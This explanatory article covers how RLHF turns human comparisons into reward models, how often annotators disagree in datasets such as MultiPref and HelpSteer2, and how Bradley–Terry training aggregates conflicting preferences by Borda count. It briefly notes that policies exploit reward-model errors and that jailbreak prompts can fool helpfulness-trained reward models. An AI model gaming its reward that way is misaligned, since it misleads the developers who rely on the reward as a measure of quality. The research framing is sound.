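# Collecting and modelling the distribution of human preferences to align large language models

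## How human comparisons become a training signal

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want as a formula, so developers rely largely on human judgment to teach the model. They show a person two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

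Usually one person, called an annotator, judges each pair of responses, and the model is trained as though everyone shared that judgment. The alternative is to ask several annotators about the same pair, record their disagreement, and learn how preferences vary across a population. A *comparison* is a prompt with two or more candidate responses, from which an annotator picks the one they prefer. *Overlap* means collecting judgments from several annotators on the same comparison, and the *vote share* is the fraction of them who prefer one response to another. The *preference distribution* is the way preferences over responses are spread across a whole population, and vote shares are the only observable part of it.

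### The standard pipeline

After its first training, a language model can predict the next word of text from the internet, but it continues whatever it receives instead of responding as an assistant would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example in which a raw model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then drifts into text about faith-based organizations and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore start by having people write good answers and training the model to imitate them. This teaches the model the right format, but for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct text to copy. Writing good answers is also expensive, and much harder than comparing two existing ones.

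*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training recipe became standard. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for some 33,000. Annotators preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

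*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. In the prompt, a person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response. The dataset entry records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not whether the person liked the more current name or the cautious tone.

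A *reward model* turns a large pile of such choices into a score for any response, including responses that no human has read. Developers usually build it from a language model: they remove the last layer, which produces words, and put in one that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the chance that a person prefers A is

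$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores higher than B by ln 4, about 1.39. The odds in favour of A are then 4 to 1, so the formula predicts that A wins 80% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the approach to modern neural networks, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

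Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. For each comparison the penalty, or loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

When A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.22 and a vote for B gives a loss of 1.61. If a hundred people vote on this pair and split 80 to 20 for A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is exactly ln 4, so minimising the loss reproduces the vote share. With only one vote, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so that comparison alone pushes the two scores apart without limit. Votes on similar comparisons that went the other way limit the gap, as do any constraints the training procedure adds.

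The last step trains the *policy*, which is the language model that will actually talk to users. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response from the policy $\pi$, and the second term a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this step, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\tau$ sets how strict the penalty is. Without it the policy tends to find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them.

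At this stage, the policy receives information about human preferences only through the reward model's score, so it cannot recover anything lost from the data before the reward model was trained. Some practices have changed since InstructGPT. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes a broad shift towards having AI models do part of the judging, but neither change recovers human preferences that were never collected.

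### Five votes, three ways to store them

If five annotators judge the same comparison and three choose A while two choose B, a dataset can store the result in several forms. We can see what each form loses by asking which other votes would have produced the same entry.

| Format | What the dataset holds | Votes that would give the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A wins | 4 to 1, 5 to 0, or a single vote for A |
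| Soft label | A: 0.6 | 6 to 4, 60 to 40, or any other three of the five choosing A |
| Separate records with annotator identity | No. 1: A; No. 2: A; No. 3: B; No. 4: A; No. 5: B | Only this one |

The *majority label* discards the margin of the vote, so a 3 to 2 split counts exactly as much in training as a unanimous verdict.

A *soft label* keeps the margin of a vote. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the loss needs only a small change, which is to weight the penalty for "A wins" by 0.6 and the penalty for "B wins" by 0.4. The loss is then lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which predicts a 60% preference for A. The method allowed for vote shares from the start. Christiano and colleagues, whose annotators compared video clips a second or two long, stored each judgment as a distribution over the two options. Since one person judged each pair, the distribution nearly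 always put all the weight on one clip, or half on each if the annotator called them equally good. The loss functions in the later language-model papers accept only a winner and a loser.

A soft label leaves out which annotator chose which response and, unless it is stored separately, the number of votes. That number matters a good deal when there are only five annotators. If the population is evenly divided, five random people will split 3 to 2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time. If 80% of the population prefers A, a 3 to 2 result in favour of A still occurs about one time in five. A label of 0.6 is therefore only a rough estimate of the population's preferences if it comes from five people, but a good one if it comes from five hundred.

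*Annotator identity* records which judgments came from the same person, with or without facts about that person such as age or country. An arbitrary number for each annotator is enough to let a researcher notice, for example, that annotators 3 and 5 also picked the shorter answer in forty other comparisons. A researcher can compute the soft label from separate records, and the majority label from the soft label, but cannot reverse either step. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), which argues for keeping disagreement in preference data, points to the public dataset HelpSteer2. It was first released with only the mean scores of its five annotators, and a later update added the individual annotations.

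Even separate records omit annotators' reasons, and often the strength of their preferences. Some early annotators at Anthropic marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. Records without a "tie" option also blur the distinction Xu and colleagues draw between disagreement and shared indifference, where everyone finds the two responses equally good. Indifferent annotators have to choose more or less at random, so their answers can look like real disagreement.

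### What can lie behind a split vote

Even when the interface has a tie button, a 3 to 2 vote may be the result of carelessness. People misread instructions, click on the wrong side or hurry through the last hour of a shift, and votes cast this way hold no information about the responses. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make such mistakes at a constant rate, even when the right choice is obvious, so their reward model assumes a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of those random answers favor the worse clip, so the predicted probability that the human chooses the better one never rises above 95%, however large the gap in scores.

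A person who reads two decent summaries of the same post with full attention may still prefer one today and the other tomorrow, because they are close in quality. The larger the gap in quality, the less the person wavers, which is the behaviour the Bradley–Terry formula describes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the formula to model one noisy or unreliable labeler. A person's standards can also drift over time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a summarizer on human comparisons. They checked for drift by putting the same type of comparison into most batches of work, and found their annotators' preferences fairly steady.

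Annotators also disagree because of stable differences between people. Xu and colleagues give an example from the MultiPref dataset in which the prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response answers no, and the other calls it an open question. Two annotators disagreed about which was better, and they would plausibly disagree again a week later. In another example, the prompt asks for recipes for five blue cocktails, and the annotators disagreed about whether the answer should open with friendly chat or go straight to the ingredients.

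The right remedy for disagreement between votes depends on its cause. Careless votes are worth filtering out or outvoting. If people waver between two responses, the model can give either one. But if 40% of users reliably dislike what the other 60% like, a model that always gives the majority's answer leaves the same 40% with an answer they dislike every time, and averaging more votes will not help them.

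### Why one label cannot separate them

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or passing mood. In a hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. 80% of the users have high incomes and always prefer other content, and the remaining 20% always prefer the grant information, so a randomly chosen user votes for other content with probability 0.8.

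Now imagine two other populations. In one, all users are alike, and each of them wavers, choosing "other content" four times out of five. In the other, everyone firmly prefers "other content", but 40% of clicks are random, half of which land on the grant. The probability of a vote for "other content" is again 0.8 in both. A single vote is one draw from that probability, and it looks the same whichever population it came from. A million single votes on a million similar comparisons help a reward model estimate the 0.8, and it will duly learn a score gap of ln 4. They do not show where the 0.8 comes from. In the mathematics of Siththaranjan and colleagues, noise within a person and differences between people both enter as hidden context, and the choice probability averages over all of it. (What a single score then does to the minority is a problem of its own.)

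Overlap alone is not enough to explain why annotators disagree. If five different people each vote once on the Pell Grant question, their votes are five draws at 0.8 in all three populations. These votes show that the comparison is contested, which one vote cannot do, but they don't show why. Finding the cause requires following individuals. When asked the same question twice, users with fixed preferences always repeat their answer, while wavering and careless users match their earlier answer only 68% of the time. Comparisons with an obvious right answer then identify the careless users, who still get a fifth of them wrong. Without repeats, annotator identity can still help if a person's votes form a pattern across many comparisons, but this assumes that the person's taste carries over from one prompt to the next.

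The early OpenAI projects offer some mixed evidence about why annotators disagree. When the researchers behind the summarizer judged comparisons independently, they agreed with one another between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on difficulty. When they had discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion therefore removed much of the disagreement, which suggests that it came from oversight or wavering, unless the researchers were simply deferring to one another. Yet when Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model did not improve, as it might have if those annotators had only been careless.

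To test roughly whether annotators differ in stable ways, Ouyang and colleagues divided the InstructGPT annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The gap is small, so most of what the models learned also applied to new annotators. But OpenAI had picked its contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers, which probably made them agree more with each other, so the result is weak evidence about the public at large.

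### What the extra labels have to prove

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same "for cost reasons", while noting that repeated labels could show where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. Their annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. All 36 come from one person, so ranking adds comparisons without adding labels from different annotators for the same comparison.

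The case for modelling the preference distribution depends partly on whether the extra labels are worth collecting. A budget of 50,000 judgments can cover 50,000 comparisons once each or 10,000 comparisons five times each. The second option includes only a fifth as many comparisons, which reduces the variety of prompts and responses. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data, delivered over about six weeks, costs roughly half a million dollars.

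It is also unclear whether the gains hold for very large models. A large enough model may have been trained on so much human argument that it can predict from the text alone where people will disagree, so single labels might work nearly as well. Or it may fit its labels more closely than a small model does, and so be even more likely to treat a 3 to 2 vote stored as "A wins" as if it were unanimous.

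## How often annotators disagree, and whether reward models notice

Whether extra labels are worth buying depends first on how often annotators disagree. For a long time outsiders could not measure this, because public preference datasets held only one label per comparison, either from a single annotator or from a merged vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual votes behind two of these datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most of the prompts in both come from real conversations with chatbots.

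### How often votes split

Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 comparisons. They could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair scored each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

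"Diverging Preferences" calls a comparison *diverging* if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out comparisons where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

These rates depend on how many people vote. If one person in ten dissents on every comparison, four annotators will split 34% of the time and twenty-five annotators 93% of the time, although the population's preferences are the same in both cases. So a rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of users dislike the majority's choice.

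Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by comparing two annotators at a time. It measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of comparisons on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of answers in random order. If both pick A half the time, chance alone gives 50% agreement, so an actual agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two answers. On MultiPref's five-point scale, "slightly better" against "significantly better" costs 1, and opposite ends of the scale cost 16.

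The result was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, the average penalty is therefore only 27% smaller than if the answers had been shuffled. Values from about 0.4 usually count as moderate agreement. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), experts who assessed suggested changes to user interfaces reached an average of 0.724. Annotators also agree more on some preference data. In *TaP* (2025), they agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, which would be a kappa of about 0.6 if each option won half the time.

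Newer counts of the same data give similar or higher rates. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes slight preferences and finds opposing votes in 45.6% of MultiPref comparisons. In HelpSteer2, 24% of responses received both low and high helpfulness scores. Two of MultiPref's four annotators on each comparison were screened experts, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that even these two disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Some of those disagreements must be mild, such as one expert choosing a tie and the other a preferred response, since fewer than half of all comparisons have opposing votes.

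*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected the most votes per comparison, with 25 people judging each of 500 comparisons. On some of them, the votes were split almost evenly among all the options. The prompts were deliberately open-ended, so this level of disagreement is probably near the upper end of what a developer would see.

### What people disagree about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new comparisons from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way.

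| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
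| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Earlier research found that annotators as a group lean towards longer answers, but individuals differ on how much they want to read.

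A HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server's strengths in the first person, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. One of the refusal examples is a prompt about designing a video game in which players overthrow the US government. One response refuses, and the other takes up the idea enthusiastically. MultiPref contains prompts from a collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals matter so much more there.

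### Preference or error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and differing interpretations play a part in more than 75% of disagreements. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that annotation error alone accounts for less than 25% of them.

The percentages in each column of the table add up to about 160% because one comparison can have several causes. Some comparisons in the "errors" row also differ in length or format, so the share caused by errors alone may be below the 14% and 24% shown, which favours the conclusion. However, the samples are small. In a sample of 50, 24% is twelve comparisons, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The three coders also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

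A bigger difficulty is that coders can't detect an annotator's own slip from the text. The "errors" row covers only mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive. In one example, a user asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a mathematical group, and the two responses name different algorithms, neither of which finds one. But if an annotator clicks on the wrong side of the necklace comparison, a coder will still see 356 words against 53 and attribute the split to verbosity. Such slips could be common. If annotators answer at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, four of them will split on about 19% of the comparisons on which they really agree. The taxonomy therefore describes how the two responses differed, and the coders had to infer why people voted as they did.

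*Diffusion Reward Models* reports that MultiPref's annotators gave fully consistent answers in 87% of cases when judging harmlessness. This is some evidence against widespread carelessness, because people clicking at random would have disagreed there too. However, annotators in a hurry could also agree by choosing "equally harmless" as an easy answer.

It is harder to rule out that individual annotators are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations do not express a stable preference. In the PRISM dataset, where people score responses on a 100-point scale, one annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. A person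 can use a rating scale inconsistently, though, and still choose the same response every time in a comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, and the responses drew on personal details from the participants' own chat histories, so the rate may not carry over to ordinary prompts. If it does, a good part of the disagreement between annotators reflects inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

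Jha's analysis suggests otherwise. Jha sorted MultiPref comparisons by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses. The experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers' in 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% of those between the most unevenly matched. If most disagreement came from people wavering between responses of similar quality, it should fall as the gap grows. The gap between two models is only a rough measure of the gap between two particular responses, but the flat pattern fits lasting differences in taste, or carelessness, better than wavering.

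The 75% figure is therefore good evidence that factual mistakes in the responses are not the main source of disagreement, but much weaker evidence that 75% of splits reflect lasting preferences. Measuring that share would require asking the same annotators the same questions twice, which Ghafouri and colleagues point out is rarely done in widely used preference datasets.

### Reward models on split comparisons

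A reward model should predict the winner with less confidence when annotators split than when they all agree, whatever the cause of the split. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. One version was trained on majority labels, and another on every annotator's vote as a separate example. On new comparisons, they converted the gap between the two responses' scores into the probability that the higher-scoring response wins.

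The table gives the average probability for each kind of MultiPref comparison. The last column is for an AI judge, a language model that receives both responses and names the better one or declares a tie.

| How the annotators voted | Reward model trained on majority labels | Reward model trained on every vote | AI judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 73% |
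| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 43% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 76% |

The reward model trained on majority labels was as confident about which response was better on diverging comparisons as on agreed ones. It did score responses closer together when annotators found them equally good, so its scores partly reflected indifference, but not disagreement. On HelpSteer2, its confidence was slightly lower on diverging comparisons (72%) than on agreed ones (75%).

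The reward model can reasonably give the winner of a 3 to 1 vote a probability of 80%. The problem is that it gives the winner of a unanimous vote the same probability, so the policy is trained to favour both winners equally strongly.

Keeping every vote did not fix this. All the probabilities fell by 8 to 14 points, so the model was less confident overall, but no gap opened between comparisons where annotators agreed and those where they disagreed. The Bradley–Terry formula does not require this outcome, since it can reproduce vote shares. But the test comparisons were new, so the model had to predict from the text alone where people would split, and the training data had not taught it to do so.

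Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could identify diverging comparisons. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random diverging comparison as more contested than a random agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, and the one trained on every vote scored 0.438. Larger ready-made reward models also scored below 0.5, with 0.494 for a Skywork model of 27 billion parameters and 0.400 for a Nemotron model of 70 billion. A distributional reward model trained on the same votes reached 0.615, so the text does contain some information about whether annotators will disagree.

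Artificial Hivemind compared six leading reward models with its 25 annotators and found that the models' scores tracked human ratings less well on comparisons where annotators disagreed. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because when people are evenly split, the average human preference is close to zero on every comparison, which leaves little variation for any model to track.

A reward model can easily score well on benchmarks without capturing disagreement among annotators. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, leaves out preference comparisons on which three annotators gave three different answers or the majority saw no difference. The best reward models match the recorded preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, yet *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models also give different scores to responses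 that are equally good. Such high benchmark scores have given developers little reason to change the method. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their models on 26 million comparisons with one winner each, using only the Bradley–Terry loss, and beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks. They had a language model rate how controversial each comparison in their first batch was, but used the ratings to guide annotation and keep the data varied, not as a training signal.

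### AI judges on split comparisons

The AI judge in the table was no less decisive than the reward models. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner a little less often when annotators diverged (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

When annotators were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge picked the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous prompts, the judge gave responses that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked the user to clarify 6.94. A model designed to ask when a request is unclear will therefore score lower, even though some users prefer to be asked.

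Model judges can reverse even a firm verdict when the order of the responses changes. Jha had three open models judge MultiPref comparisons twice, once in each order, and they reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of the comparisons. All three also agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Using more judges might not restore the missing disagreement, since the AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for humans.

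However, the wording of the question may matter. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked language models questions about court opinions and allowed "hard to say" as an answer. The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. Those questions did not involve choosing between two responses, but the result suggests that language models can pick up some human disagreement when the format lets them express it.

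## What a single reward score does with conflicting preferences

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested could not predict which new comparisons would divide people. Better training might fix that, but a reward model would still give each response one number, so where people disagree, training would have to combine their preferences by some rule. The rule, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identified, comes with the Bradley–Terry loss, so few developers choose it deliberately.

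### A model of hidden context

The Bradley–Terry model gives a response $a$ a single value. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace this with $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context of the judgment. A person in context $z$ votes for whichever response is worth more to them, and tosses a coin if the two are equal. All the reward model can learn from is the chance that a random person in a random context votes for $a$ over $b$:

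$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

The hidden context can also be the question the annotator was asked, rather than the annotator's identity or mood. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues had a language model relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

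A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both sets.

### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

The *Borda count* of a response is its average chance of being preferred to another response. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent rule for elections in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count.

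To see why, take one prompt with several responses. Assume that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the supply of votes is unlimited, and that the reward model is free to give each response any score. If the score $r(a)$ rises slightly, the loss on the pair $a$ and $b$ changes at the rate

$$\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - p(a,b),$$

which is the predicted chance that $a$ wins minus the actual chance. At the lowest loss, these differences must cancel out over all of $a$'s rivals:

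$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The trained model therefore predicts every response's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The right-hand side, divided by the number of rivals, is the Borda count of $a$.

Now suppose that $a$ has a higher score than $b$. Under the formula, $a$ is more likely than $b$ to beat any third response, and more likely than not to beat $b$. So $a$ has the higher predicted average, and since predicted and actual averages are equal, it also has the higher Borda count.

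*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda order.

Real reward models fall short of this ideal because they score all responses with the same parameters and cannot adjust one score without moving others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features of the text can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This cannot happen when each response's score can be set independently.

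### The grant example with numbers

In the college-admissions example, 80% of users prefer a response without information about the Pell Grant, and 20% prefer one with it. With only these two responses, the Borda count of each is its share of the vote.

The original example puts no figures on how much users care, so suppose that leaving the information out is worth 1 unit to each high-income user, who is spared an irrelevant paragraph. Including it is worth 10 units to each low-income user, who may not otherwise learn how to pay for college. The average benefit of including it is

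$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2 \text{ units per user}.$$

The votes still split 80 to 20, so the reward model learns a gap of ln 4 in favour of leaving the grant out. The gap would be the same if the low-income students' need were 1,000 units. Training a policy on this reward can then produce a model that almost never mentions the grant.

These users always vote for the response they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people sometimes vote against their preference, but less often when it is stronger, so their votes contain some information about strength of preference. If all users vote this way with the strengths above, high-income users choose to leave the information out 73% of the time and low-income users almost never do. The overall vote for leaving it out falls from 80% to 58%, and the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 0.34. This gap is closer to the average benefit but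 still has the wrong sign. Raising the low-income users' need from 10 units to 100 changes the gap by less than 0.0001, because they already vote to include the information almost every time.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) finds the same effect in a more general setting, where each user's preferences are linear in the features of a response and the differences in features follow a normal distribution. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of users' tastes that gives less weight to people with firm preferences. Each user's weight depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the user's chance of choosing the first response. This is 0.25 when the user is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 when the user is 99% likely to choose one of them.

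### A divisive favourite against a safe second choice

With three or more responses, Bradley–Terry training may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which one response has the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others, but does not get the highest score.

| Response | What it is worth to people | Average value | Votes won against the others | Borda count |
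|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

B comes first because it beats C so easily. If C were not among the responses, A would lead B by 60 to 40.

Reducing the votes to majority labels changes the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. This ranking happens to match the order of average value, but on the grant question, training on majority labels favours leaving the information out even more strongly than training on the full votes does.

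An option's Borda count depends on which other options it is compared with, so the reward model's ranking does too. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each political group valued each option and calculated the Borda counts that unlimited comparisons would give. Changing only how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

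The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count, because two groups out of three prefer them to long summaries and two out of three prefer them to short ones. Length was the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so such cases are probably common. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the Borda rule gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

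### When the score does follow average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find a condition under which the score ranks responses by their average value. Each person's value for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. The two rankings agree if the deviations are independent across responses, have the same distribution for every response, and meet a technical condition that ordinary distributions such as the normal satisfy. When opinions of every response are equally spread out, a response with a higher average is more likely to be preferred over any given alternative.

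This condition holds well when annotators agree on quality but misjudge each response by a random amount. It often fails when people have lasting differences, because some responses are more divisive than others. If leaving out the grant information is worth 0 to everyone, including it is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the rest, so users disagree only about the response that includes it.

A simulation in the same paper shows how much the ranking can be distorted when people disagree more about some responses than others. Each response is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. For a response at 0.8 or above, half the people value it at double its number and the other half at zero, so its average value is still its number. A response at 0.9 has the same Borda count as one at 0.4, and standard training learned scores that closely matched the Borda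 counts.

A response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings, so it depends only on the order in which each person ranks the responses. People who value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2 rank A first, and they would add just as much to A's count if they valued it at 3.1.

### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

No training method can recover the average from these votes, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two invented populations. In both, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Both populations split their votes evenly between A and B, but B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Any method must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong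 about at least one.

That proof assumes people always vote for the option they prefer, but the difficulty remains when they sometimes vote against it. If the users of the admissions chatbot vote by the Bradley–Terry formula, 58% of votes go to leaving the grant information out. The result would be the same if everyone preferred to leave it out by only 0.34 units. Yet including the information is better on average for the first population and worse for the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises whenever the probability of a vote is not a linear function of the gap in value. Votes reveal only the average probability, and the average gap cannot be calculated from it.

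Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They measure value on a scale from 0 to 1 and let people vote by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant $\beta$ for how sharply votes respond to value. They then compare the best achievable average value with the average that a method delivers. If each person votes only once and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a ratio below

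$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 5$, people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5, so in the worst case any method achieves only about 39% of the best possible average. In the proof, a small minority cares intensely about one response, the majority is almost indifferent, and the group sizes are chosen so that every comparison splits evenly.

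Borda count has a weaker guarantee. Its ratio is at most the square of the expression above, so at $\beta = 5$ it achieves at least 16% of the best average. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time over any other policy rather than to maximise a score, achieves the 39%. These figures are for the least favourable populations, and typical losses may be much smaller.

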